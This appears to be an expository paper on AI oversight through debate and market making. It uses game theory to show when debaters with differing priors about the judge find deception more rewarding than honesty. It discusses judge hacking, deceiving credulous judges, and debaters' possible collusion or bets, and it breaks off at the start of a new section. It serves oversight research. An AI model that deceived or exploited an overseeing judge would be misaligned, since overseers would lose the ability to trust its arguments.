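# Incentive compatibility of debate and market-based oversight when agents hold different priors

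## Oversight by debate and by markets, and what makes honesty pay

Debate and market-based oversight are two proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and the one the judge picks as the winner receives a reward. In the market version, an AI system earns its reward by predicting what the judge will finally believe. Both proposals aim to make honesty the policy that earns the most reward.

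Suppose one debater expects the judge to check every citation, and the other expects the judge to go by fluency and confidence. The first has a reason to argue honestly, but the second may not, even though both face the same judge and the same reward rule. Whether a debater expects honesty to be rewarded therefore depends on the debater's beliefs about the judge as well as on the rule. Debaters who disagree about the judge may also both expect to profit from betting against each other on the verdict.

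Debaters often give incompatible estimates of their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten large language models on six policy motions and privately asked each model for its chance of winning. Before seeing any opposing argument, the models estimated 72.9% on average, so the two sides' chances added up to about 146%, even though only one side could win. By the closing round the average had risen to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chance at 75% or more. The models had nothing at stake when they gave these figures, so it is unclear whether they would have acted on them.

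### Why oversight needs incentives

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker judge supervises AI systems whose work it cannot check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explained the need for it by sorting tasks by what a person can contribute. For the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image, a person demonstrates the right behaviour and the machine imitates it. For harder tasks, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person cannot easily demonstrate the behaviour but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. For still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to find, or the person cannot assess them even after someone points them out.

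*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two aims of scalable oversight. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the other is a check that catches a model when it says something false. The paper measures the incentive for honesty, which concerns the training method, as the score an agent earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it would earn by arguing for the false one. For example, if the judge ends up 80% confident in the agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth and 60% confident when it lies, the difference on a logarithmic scale is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

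The judge's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. A judge who believed whatever the model said would often be right, because current models mostly argue for the correct answer when they are free to choose (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems). Such a judge would still reward a lie exactly as much as the truth, and the score difference would show this. But the score difference is based on the judge's actual reactions, while a debater decides how to behave based on the reactions it expects.

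In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) offer one reading of "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent choices. If a system chooses consistently, an observer can describe it as if it maximised some payoff. Beliefs can be read in the same way. Saying that a debater thinks the judge is 80% likely to be careful means that it argues as a payoff-maximiser with that belief would.

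### The debate game

In the basic debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its probability of winning.

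Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of destinations, and two able opponents have chosen that line by each attacking what they thought was the other's weakest point. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues call central and regard as empirical. If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

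A result from complexity theory gives the hope some support. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input. If this algorithm judges answers directly, it can handle the class NP, which consists of questions with quickly checkable evidence. If it judges debates with optimal play, it can handle PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe is much larger. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this process on the half Bob names until the range holds a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number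 is prime.

In this argument the judge is a fixed algorithm, and optimal play assumes that both agents know how it decides, so they cannot disagree about the judge. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and leave the question of whether debate works with human judges to experiment. Their experiment used a machine as judge, an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the six pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. OpenAI's account gives the same result as the lying debater winning 11.1% of the games.

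### Paying for a prediction of the judge

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the contest between two advocates with a forecast. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then produces the text that will move the human furthest from that prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions settle. The developers keep the predictor and discard its adversary. In the market analogy, the predictor sets a price and the adversary trades against it, profiting when its arguments shift the human's opinion. The reward depends on what the human believes, not directly on the truth, so an agent's view of how the human reacts matters as much as it does in a debate.

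### Two debaters and two kinds of judge

In a small example, debaters A and B each argue either honestly or deceptively. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both argue in the same way, each wins with probability 0.5. If one is honest and the other deceptive, the honest debater wins with probability 0.9 before a careful judge and 0.3 before a credulous one. In the tables, the first number in each cell is A's chance of winning and the second is B's.

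Careful judge:

| | B honest | B deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| A deceptive | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Credulous judge:

| | B honest | B deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| A deceptive | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, although 0.9 is close to what the honest side achieved in the digit experiment. The two kinds of judge have some basis in research. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a difference between two kinds of judge that a debater might well meet, and it describes judge hacking, in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's intuitions and biases. A debater that does not know who will read the transcript has good reason to be unsure which table applies.

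### Beliefs, payoffs and equilibrium

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives any private information, which is information that others may lack. Its posterior is the prior updated on that information by Bayes' rule. Suppose agent A starts with a probability of 0.6 that the judge is careful rather than credulous. A then learns that this judge caught a false citation in an earlier debate, which a careful judge would do with probability 0.8 and a credulous one with probability 0.3. A's posterior probability that the judge is careful is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8.

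An agent's expected payoff from a way of arguing is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the agent's probabilities. With a posterior of 0.8, A expects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 from arguing honestly against a deceptive opponent.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total. Here the total is 1, and subtracting one half from each payoff makes it zero without changing incentives. Vojtěch Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that this property is critical for making debate work, and that seemingly helpful modifications may break debate by removing it. Actual payoffs add up to 1 in every debate, but the debaters' expected payoffs are guaranteed to do so only if both debaters use the same probabilities.

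A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When agents have private information, a strategy specifies what an agent will do for each thing it might learn, and the corresponding concept is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, gives the standard formulation, in which all players start from the same prior and each knows that the others do. The notes describe this as a strong assumption. Under it, players' beliefs differ only because their information differs.

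### Three strengths of incentive compatibility

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' behaviour into outcomes and rewards. It is incentive compatible if honest behaviour maximises each agent's expected reward. For AI agents, which act as well as report, Bergemann and colleagues require that the agent do best by both reporting truthfully and then following the designer's recommendation. Incentive compatibility comes in three strengths, which differ in how much an agent has to believe before honesty is its best choice. In what follows, u(H, y; s) is the payoff of an agent that is honest while its opponent does y and the facts are s, and u(D, y; s) is the payoff of deception. The facts include everything the agents may be unsure of, such as the kind of judge.

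Honesty is a dominant strategy if u(H, y; s) ≥ u(D, y; s) for every action y by the opponent and every state of the facts s. The agent then doesn't need any beliefs about its opponent or the facts to choose honesty, so two agents will both be honest even if their priors are very different.

Ex post incentive compatibility is a weaker condition, requiring only that u(H, H; s) ≥ u(D, H; s) for every s. If its opponent is honest, an agent would not regret its own honesty even after learning s. The agent's prior over the facts therefore doesn't matter, but the agent must still expect its opponent to be honest.

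Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that, when the opponent is honest, honesty does at least as well on average as any other strategy under the agent's posterior. Both kinds of belief matter here. A designer who checks the condition under one prior has not shown that it holds for an agent with a different prior.

Researchers still use the weaker conditions because the stronger ones often cannot be met. Brown University's notes show that a game may have no dominant-strategy or ex post equilibrium, whereas a finite game always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily an honest one.

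Proposals for debate differ in the equilibrium concept they rely on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees in dominant strategies, and contrasts it with an earlier design, prover-estimator debate, whose average-case guarantees rest on a weaker equilibrium concept. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument relies on the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game. The UK's AI Security Institute asks in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, under what assumptions debate protocols fail and which equilibrium concepts suit AI agents.

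A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy before one fixed judge covers every opponent a debater might meet before that judge, but it doesn't cover other judges. If the debaters are unsure which judge they face, honesty is guaranteed to remain optimal despite their differing beliefs only if the dominance inequality holds for each judge they consider possible.

### Different information, different priors and a shared mistake

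Debaters can disagree about the judge just because they have different information. Suppose A and B both start with a probability of 0.6 that the judge is careful, and only A hears of the false citation. A moves to 0.8 and B stays at 0.6. If B learns what A knows, B also moves to 0.8 and they agree again. Economists have proved no-trade theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, agents who share a prior but have different information have no bet that both would want to make.

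Agents with different priors can still disagree after sharing their information. If B starts at 0.2 instead and both hear of the citation, A again arrives at 0.8, while B arrives at 0.4. They have the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, but A still thinks a careful judge is twice as likely as B does. Bergemann and colleagues allow the designer and an agent to disagree in this way about how likely each state of the world is, as long as they agree on which states are possible.

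Different information alone does not explain the overconfidence of the debaters in Prasad and Nguyen. If both sides had started from the same prior, and it matched the real frequencies, their confidences would have summed to 100% on average over many debates, even if each side had information the other lacked. Copies of the same model also disagreed about their chances. When told that their opponent was equally capable, they still gave themselves a 64.1% chance of winning on average at the start, and this dropped to 50.0% only when the prompt stated the odds outright.

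Debaters can also agree and be wrong. Suppose A and B both assign a probability of 0.9 to the judge being careful, but the judge is credulous. Their expected payoffs add up to 1 and they have nothing to bet about, yet both misjudge which way of arguing wins. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came close to producing this error. They asked models which side of a moral or political question they would rather defend, and described a judge whose outlook clashed with the models' own earlier answers. The models switched sides far more often than they did without the description. However, the judge that decided the debates did not have the outlook they had adapted to, and was only instructed to remain objective.

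## What a common prior is and why it rules out betting

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, economists and game theorists used a simple model of what agents know to work out when agents with different information or priors can find a bet that both expect to win.

### States, partitions and the common prior assumption

The model begins with a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything the agents might be unsure about. Each agent has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within that cell.

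*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. Agent A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, while agent B can tell only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Both start with a probability of 1/5 for each state. If the true state is 3, A is certain that the state is 3 or lower, but B gives this a probability of only 1/3 because B cannot rule out 4 and 5. They disagree only because they have learned different things.

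The common prior assumption holds if every agent's beliefs can be derived from a single probability distribution p over the states. That is, an agent in any cell C must assign any event E the probability p(E and C) / p(C).

John Harsanyi introduced the assumption in 1967–68 to deal with games in which players do not know one another's payoffs. In such a game, a player needs beliefs about its opponent's payoffs, beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that chance first draws a type for each player from a distribution that all the players know. A player's type fixes its payoffs and beliefs, and each player sees only its own type. This turns the problem into an ordinary game with a chance move at the start. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that most work on differing information in economics and game theory relied on a common prior,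 and more than twenty years later Hellman judged in *Almost Common Priors* that this was still true.

Agents can satisfy the common prior assumption without having started with the same prior. In the five-state example, suppose A had started with 1/6 on each of states 1, 2 and 3 and 1/4 on each of states 4 and 5. After learning its cell, A would hold the same beliefs as in the original example. Since agents bet on the beliefs they have at the time, Hellman and Pintér conclude that it matters only whether a single prior could have produced all the agents' beliefs. In the results that follow, "having a common prior" means that such a prior exists.

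### Why agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the partition model, this means the fact holds throughout the smallest set of states that contains the true state and consists of whole cells for every agent. In the five-state example, this set contains all five states because state 3 links A's lower cell to B's upper one.

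Aumann proved his agreement theorem in the 1976 article *Agreeing to Disagree*. If agents have a common prior, update on their partitions by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

To prove this, let M be the smallest set described above, and suppose it is common knowledge that A gives the event probability a and B gives it probability b. Then A gives the event probability a in each of A's cells inside M. The prior probability of the event given M is a weighted average of A's probabilities in those cells, so it also equals a. By the same reasoning, it equals b. Because A and B have the same prior, a and b must be equal. If their priors differed, each average would use weights from a different prior, so a and b could differ.

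The five-state disagreement is consistent with the theorem. A is certain that the number is 3 or lower and B puts the chance at 1/3, but B does not know that A is certain. As far as B can tell, the number might be 4, in which case A would be certain that it is above 3.

### Why new information does not lead to a bet

The five-state example raises the possibility that agents with a common prior could still bet when their probabilities are not common knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, showed with a numerical example why they would not. Their numbers work equally well for two debaters and a judge. Suppose the judge is equally likely to be careful or credulous, and a file on the judge contains a grade from 1 to 5. Both debaters start with these probabilities:

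| Grade | Careful judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Debater A learns whether the grade is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Debater B learns whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Someone then proposes that B pay A a dollar if the judge is careful and that A pay B a dollar if the judge is credulous.

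Suppose the grade is 3. A knows it is 3 or 4, so A's probability that the judge is careful is 0.20 / 0.30, or 2/3. B knows it is 2 or 3, so B's probability that the judge is credulous is also 2/3. Each would accept the bet on its own information. Each would also still accept after reasoning one step about the other. A can infer that B would want the bet whether the grade was 3 or 4, so A seems to learn nothing from B's acceptance.

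The bet loses its appeal once each debater considers what the other's acceptance implies. If the grade were 1, B would know it and refuse, since a judge with that grade is careful with probability 0.8. So if A had seen {1, 2}, B's acceptance would mean that the grade was 2, where the judge is careful with probability only 0.25, and A would refuse. By the same reasoning, A would refuse at grade 5, so B would refuse after seeing {4, 5}. The only grade at which both would accept is 3, but there the two kinds of judge are equally likely and the bet is worth nothing to either debater, so both would decline if they disliked risk even slightly.

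Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem has four premises:

- Before any private information arrives, the agents' holdings are efficient. By their own prior beliefs, no trade that depends on the facts affecting their payoffs would make one of them better off without making another worse off.
- No agent enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The agents agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under each possible set of facts. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant.
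- At the time of the trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every agent likes it at least as well as not trading.

Under these premises every agent is indifferent between trading and not trading, and strictly risk-averse agents do not trade at all.

To see why, suppose some agent strictly gained. The agents could then have agreed in advance to make this trade only if the state was in M, the smallest set used in the agreement theorem. Each agent expects no loss in any of its cells inside M, so every agent would have accepted that agreement at the start, and one would have strictly preferred it. Concordant beliefs let the agents average out any payments that depend only on the evidence, which leaves an equally attractive trade that depends on the facts. But such a trade cannot exist if the agents' holdings were already efficient.

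The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would not join a club willing to have him. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) extends the theorem to traders who accept one after another, as AI agents exchanging messages might.

The premises do not require a common prior. A could put the probability that the judge is careful at 0.8 and B could put it at 0.3, as long as they agreed on what the evidence meant. But efficiency requires that they have already made every trade this disagreement made attractive, and two debaters who have just met have had no chance to do so.

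### Without a common prior, there is a bet

The converse holds in finite models: if agents have no common prior, they can find a bet. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, states the result for agents who care only about their expected payments. A trade specifies a payment to each agent in each state, and it is feasible if the payments in each state add up to no more than zero. It is acceptable if no agent expects a loss, whatever it has learned, and at least one agent expects a gain in some case. A feasible and acceptable trade exists exactly when the agents have no common prior.

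James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos showed in 1983 that a common prior rules out such bets. Morris traces the converse to his own 1991 thesis, published in 1994, and to Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle in 1990. Yossi Feinberg found it independently in his 1996 thesis, published in 2000.

Dov Samet's 1998 geometric proof also shows how to construct the bet. Each agent has a set of priors that could have produced its beliefs, made up of all the weighted averages of the beliefs it would hold in its different cells. Any prior in both A's set and B's set is a common prior. If the sets do not overlap, a flat surface can separate them. This surface gives each state a number such that A always expects the number to be above some threshold and B always expects it to be below. If B pays A the number minus the threshold, both expect to gain.

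Suppose debater A assigns probability 0.8 to the judge being careful, and debater B assigns 0.3. They have no private information, and each knows the other's probability. Each collection is then a single point, and any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 separates them. With a threshold of 0.55, A pays B 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the judge is careful. A expects to gain 80 − 55 = 25 cents, and B expects to gain 55 − 30 = 25 cents. At a price of 70 cents, A would expect to gain 10 cents and B 40. Their expected gains add up to 50 cents at either price, although their actual gains always add up to zero. This difference is the perceived surplus. The debaters can each influence the verdict, but not which judge they get.

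In the grading example, the debaters' probabilities for a careful judge were also far apart, 2/3 and 1/3. They would not bet, because each would have learned something from the other's willingness to accept. When the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, each debater already knows the other's opinion and does not consider it evidence.

A common prior may also rule out less betting than it seems to. Hellman and Pintér describe two agents who both learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. In {1, 2} both give each state a probability of 1/2. In {3, 4} one agent thinks the two states equally likely, while the other is certain of state 3. The distribution that puts 1/2 on state 1 and 1/2 on state 2 is technically a common prior, because it is consistent with both agents' beliefs. But if they learn that the state is 3 or 4, there is a bet that both want to make. Debaters could be in this position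 if they agreed about human judges but disagreed about AI judges, and then found out that the judge was an AI. To rule out such cases, the common prior must give positive probability to every situation the agents might find themselves in, as Morris's version of the theorem requires.

### Priors that are nearly the same

Taken literally, the condition is very strict. Two debaters with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79 and no private information have no common prior, so there is a bet they would both accept, though each would expect to gain little from it. Hellman measures how far a pair of agents is from having a common prior. He finds the closest pair of priors, one for each agent, that could have produced their beliefs, sums the absolute differences between them across states, and halves the total. The result, ε, is 0 if the agents have a common prior and is at most 1.

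Hellman then proves that if it is common knowledge that A expects a quantity f to be at least a and B expects it to be at most b, then a cannot exceed b by more than 2ε times the largest absolute value of f. For the probability of an event, the largest possible gap is ε. Aumann's agreement theorem is the special case in which ε = 0.

Suppose debater A thinks the judge is careful with probability 0.8, and debater B with probability 0.3. Their probabilities differ by 0.5 for both a careful and a credulous judge, so ε = 0.5. Let f be 100 dollars if the judge is careful and −100 dollars if the judge is credulous. A expects 60 dollars and B expects −40, so the gap is 100 dollars, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.5 × 100. If their probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, ε would be 0.01 and the gap could be at most 2 dollars.

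It also cannot be common knowledge that both sides of a bet expect to gain more than ε times the largest payment. With ε = 0.01 and payments of up to 100 dollars, each side's limit is one dollar. Hellman notes that a high enough transaction cost would deter the agents from such a bet. But the limit rises with the stakes. Debaters who could wager 100,000 dollars on the same small disagreement might each expect to gain up to 1,000 dollars, so nearly common priors give an overseer little protection unless something also limits the stakes.

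### Whether rational agents must share a prior

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so if they disagree, they must have learned different things. Critics reply that Bayes' rule determines how an agent updates its prior, but not which prior it starts with. Economists do not expect rational people to have the same tastes, and these critics see no more reason to expect the same priors. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris rejected the idea that rationality requires a common prior.

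In 1998, Faruk Gul questioned what the common prior assumption means. As Hellman summarises his objections, an observer often sees only agents' current beliefs, and some sets of current beliefs could not have come from any common prior. Gul also doubted that there was ever a relevant earlier stage at which the agents had no information. Aumann replied in the same volume of *Econometrica*, and Morris describes a vigorous debate in the 1990s about how to interpret a common prior when a model has no earlier stage. Feinberg wanted to characterise the assumption using current beliefs alone, and the no-bet theorem does this. The theorem settles what the assumption means, because an observer who knows nothing about the agents' past can in principle look for a bet they would all accept. But it gives no reason to expect that the agents' beliefs will rule out such a bet.

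The dispute mattered to Aumann's wider argument that rational Bayesian players would end up in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players act on possibly related signals, and none gains by departing from what its signal recommends. Hédoin (2016) points out in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this argument depends on the common prior assumption. Nau and McCardle tried to reach the same conclusion without that assumption by requiring that an outsider could not make a sure profit from bets with the players. Morris observes that their condition implicitly amounts to a common prior.

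A more practical defence of the common prior is that without one, a model can produce almost any outcome and so explains nothing. Hellman's bound weakens this argument, because the distance between agents' beliefs limits how far they can knowingly disagree. He also cites his result with Samet that the sets of beliefs consistent with a common prior are a topologically small part of all possible sets, so a typical set of beliefs has no common prior.

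The critics have the stronger case that rational agents can hold different priors. Two debaters facing an unfamiliar kind of judge could start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 that the judge is careful, and both could update correctly on everything they see. At most one of those probabilities matches how often such judges are careful, but neither debater has broken a rule of probability. An argument for debate that relies on a common prior therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that the particular debaters have one.

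### When private information blocks the bet

Different starting probabilities do not always lead to a bet. Suppose A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.3, and A then finds out for certain which judge they will have. B knows that A has found out, but not what A learned. A's probability is now either 1 or 0, and any prior could have led to those beliefs, including B's prior of 0.3. The two therefore have a common prior in the sense that matters for betting, and no bet is acceptable to both, because B can see that A would take only the winning side.

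This example fits a general result of Hellman's. Learning more can never increase ε, and enough information always reduces it to zero, provided that the agents don't start by ruling out any state their information allows. The number of steps this can take depends on how many states and cells there are, but not on how far apart the agents began. *On the impossibility of insider trade in rational expectations equilibria* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for asset markets. If one of the traders knows an asset's true value, speculative trade cannot occur in an equilibrium where traders draw the right inferences from prices.

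If A's private information is less certain, the debaters can still bet, but over a narrower range of prices. Suppose A runs a private test that identifies the judge correctly 95% of the time, whichever kind of judge it is. Without the test, a price of 55 cents suited both debaters. With it, A buys at 55 cents only if the result is "careful", because A's probability falls to 0.17 after the other result. B knows this, so B treats A's willingness to buy at 55 as evidence that the result was "careful". Given that result, B's probability would be (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.89, and B would expect to lose about 34 cents by selling at 55. A's probability after the same result is about 0.99, so they can still agree on a price between 89 and 99 cents. The test has narrowed the range of acceptable prices from 50 cents to about 10.

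Morris describes his 1994 article as showing this effect more generally. When agents' signals are private, a trade has to give them a reason to reveal those signals honestly, so fewer differences in priors lead to trade. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that private information often impedes trade between agents with different priors, just as it does between agents with a common one, and that trade follows the direction of the agents' disagreement, not of their private information. Sometimes the agents' information can rule out trade by itself. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) identifies a condition on that information, threshold verifiability, that holds exactly when no set of priors would let the agents trade on commonly known differences in their valuations of a security.

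### A no-trade theorem for different priors

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019) argue in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors* that the classical no-trade theorem holds even when agents have different priors, as long as their rationality is common knowledge. This at first seems to contradict the no-bet theorem. Debaters who assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 can both be fully rational, know that they are, and still want to bet.

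The two results probably differ because they concern different kinds of trade. Hellman and Pintér remark that no trade and no betting are not quite the same, citing Gizatulina and Hellman. In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, trade means a further exchange prompted by new information after the agents have reached an efficient position. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, reports a result of this kind by James Dow, Vicente Madrigal and Sérgio Werlang that explicitly allows different priors. It requires complete markets, in which agents can make contracts that depend on any event. The agents could therefore have made earlier contracts conditional on whatever later becomes common knowledge, so learning it gives them no new reason to trade. Neeman attributes the apparent conflict with Morris's 1994 results to different definitions of an efficient starting position.

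The no-bet theorem, by contrast, starts with agents who have not yet traded. If this reading is right, both results hold. The debaters at 0.8 and 0.3 bet as soon as they can, and new information then gives them no reason to bet again. If they care only about expected payments and can stake as much as they like, they never reach an efficient position, because both expect to profit from every additional dollar they stake. An overseer's main concern is the first bet, which a theorem that starts after that bet does not rule out.

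Gizatulina and Hellman add that trade becomes acceptable again if one party assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. Neeman had found something similar for agents with a common prior. In his model, an irrational trader is one who sometimes acts against its own interest, for example by arriving late at the office and missing an opportunity. Large trades can take place even if every trader is rational and almost certain that the others are too, as long as some suspect that others might suspect irrationality. Language models would have grounds for stronger doubts, given the overconfidence of the debaters in Prasad and Nguyen.

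## Honesty in debate when the debaters disagree about the judge

Suppose two debaters have different priors about the judge but cannot bet on the difference, and their rewards depend only on the verdict. Their disagreement can still affect whether they are honest.

### When both debaters expect to do better than even

The judge may be one of several types, such as careful or credulous. Let p_A(j) and p_B(j) be the probabilities that debaters A and B assign to type j. Let s be the debaters' pair of strategies, and let V_j(s) be A's chance of winning under s before a judge of type j. The debaters agree on every V_j(s) and disagree only about how likely each type is.

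A's expected payoff is then:

E_A(s) = Σ p_A(j)·V_j(s)

B wins whenever A loses, and B's probabilities add up to 1, so B's expected payoff is:

E_B(s) = Σ p_B(j)·(1 − V_j(s)) = 1 − Σ p_B(j)·V_j(s)

Adding the two gives:

E_A(s) + E_B(s) = 1 + Σ (p_A(j) − p_B(j))·V_j(s)

The sum on the right is the perceived surplus. It is zero if the debaters have the same prior. It is also zero if their strategies give A the same chance of winning before every type of judge, because the differences between the two priors then cancel out. If there are only two types, careful and credulous, and A and B assign probabilities a and b to the careful type, the surplus is (a − b)·(V_careful − V_credulous).

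This number is negative for some pairs of strategies, but not in equilibrium if the debate is symmetric, meaning that two debaters who argue in the same way have equal chances before every judge. Either debater could then copy the other's strategy and expect 0.5, so in equilibrium each must expect at least 0.5, and their expectations add up to at least 1.

The usual analysis of a constant-sum game relies on minimax reasoning. Debater A chooses its best strategy by assuming that debater B will do whatever is worst for A. This assumption is reasonable because A's loss is B's gain. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a standard consequence of this reasoning, which is that a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. They can therefore speak of the value of a debate without asking which equilibrium the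 debaters reach.

If the debaters have different priors about the judge, B tries to minimise A's chance of winning under B's prior. The strategy B chooses may not be the one that is worst for A under A's own prior. A can still calculate the lowest chance of winning it should expect, but it can no longer use that calculation to predict how B will argue.

Irving and colleagues also use the zero-sum property to argue that agents' memory of earlier debates doesn't change optimal play, because an agent in a repeated zero-sum game does at least as well by treating each debate separately. This reasoning doesn't apply when both debaters expect a surplus, and they may then think they can gain from an agreement with each other.

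### The point at which deception pays

In the example with two kinds of judge, an honest debater beats a deceptive one with probability 0.9 before a careful judge and 0.3 before a credulous one. If both debaters are honest or both are deceptive, each wins half the time. Let p be the probability a debater assigns to the judge being careful.

Against a deceptive opponent, the debater expects 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p from honesty and 0.5 from deception. Against an honest opponent, it expects 0.5 from honesty and 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.6p from deception. In both cases, honesty is at least as good if p is at least 1/3, and deception is better if p is lower. The debater therefore has a dominant strategy given its own belief about the judge, and it doesn't need to know what its opponent believes.

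| A's p | B's p | How they argue | A expects | B expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Both honestly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Both deceptively | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | A honestly, B deceptively | 0.84 | 0.58 | 1.42 |

Two debaters with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 are both honest despite their wide disagreement, while two who share a belief of 0.2 both deceive. If A's belief is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, A argues honestly, B deceives, and each expects to win more often than not.

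Suppose that 60% of judges are careful. Honesty is then the better policy, and a debater who puts that share at 0.2 deceives only because its estimate is too low. Lowering the other debater's estimate to 0.2 would remove the disagreement, but then both would deceive. So in this example the dishonesty comes from a mistaken belief rather than from disagreement itself. Disagreement is still a warning sign, because if one debater's estimate is above 1/3 and the other's is below, at least one of them is wrong about whether honesty or deception wins more often.

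If fewer than a third of judges are careful, deception wins more often than honesty, and debaters with accurate beliefs will deceive. The overseer then needs better judges. If training raised the honest debater's chance of winning before a credulous judge from 0.3 to 0.4, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 0.2. At 0.5 it would fall to zero, and honesty would be dominant whatever the debater believed about the judge.

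The debaters at 0.9 and 0.5 also show how minimax reasoning fails. If B switched from honesty to deception, B's own expectation would fall by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. In a constant-sum game A's expectation would rise by the same amount, but here it would rise by 0.34, to 0.84.

These debaters can ignore each other's beliefs because both choose between the same two ways of arguing. If their roles differ, one debater's mistake can make the other dishonest. Suppose A gives an answer, and B responds either by checking A's sources or with a fluent rebuttal. The invented numbers below are A's chances of winning:

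| Judge | A's answer | B checks sources | B gives a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Honest | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Careful | Deceptive | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Credulous | Honest | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Credulous | Deceptive | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Suppose 90% of judges are careful and A knows this. If B knows it too, B does best by checking the sources, whatever A does. A then expects a payoff of 0.6 from honesty and 0.16 from deception, so A is honest. If B instead thinks only 20% of judges are careful, B does best with a rebuttal, whatever A does. If A knows that B thinks this, A expects 0.67 from honesty and 0.77 from deception, so A deceives. A's belief about the judge is accurate in both cases. A deceives in the second because B's mistaken belief means nobody will check the sources.

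### What a debater must believe about its opponent

Researchers have proved guarantees for several debate protocols. The guarantees differ in how much a debater must know or assume about its opponent before honesty is its best policy.

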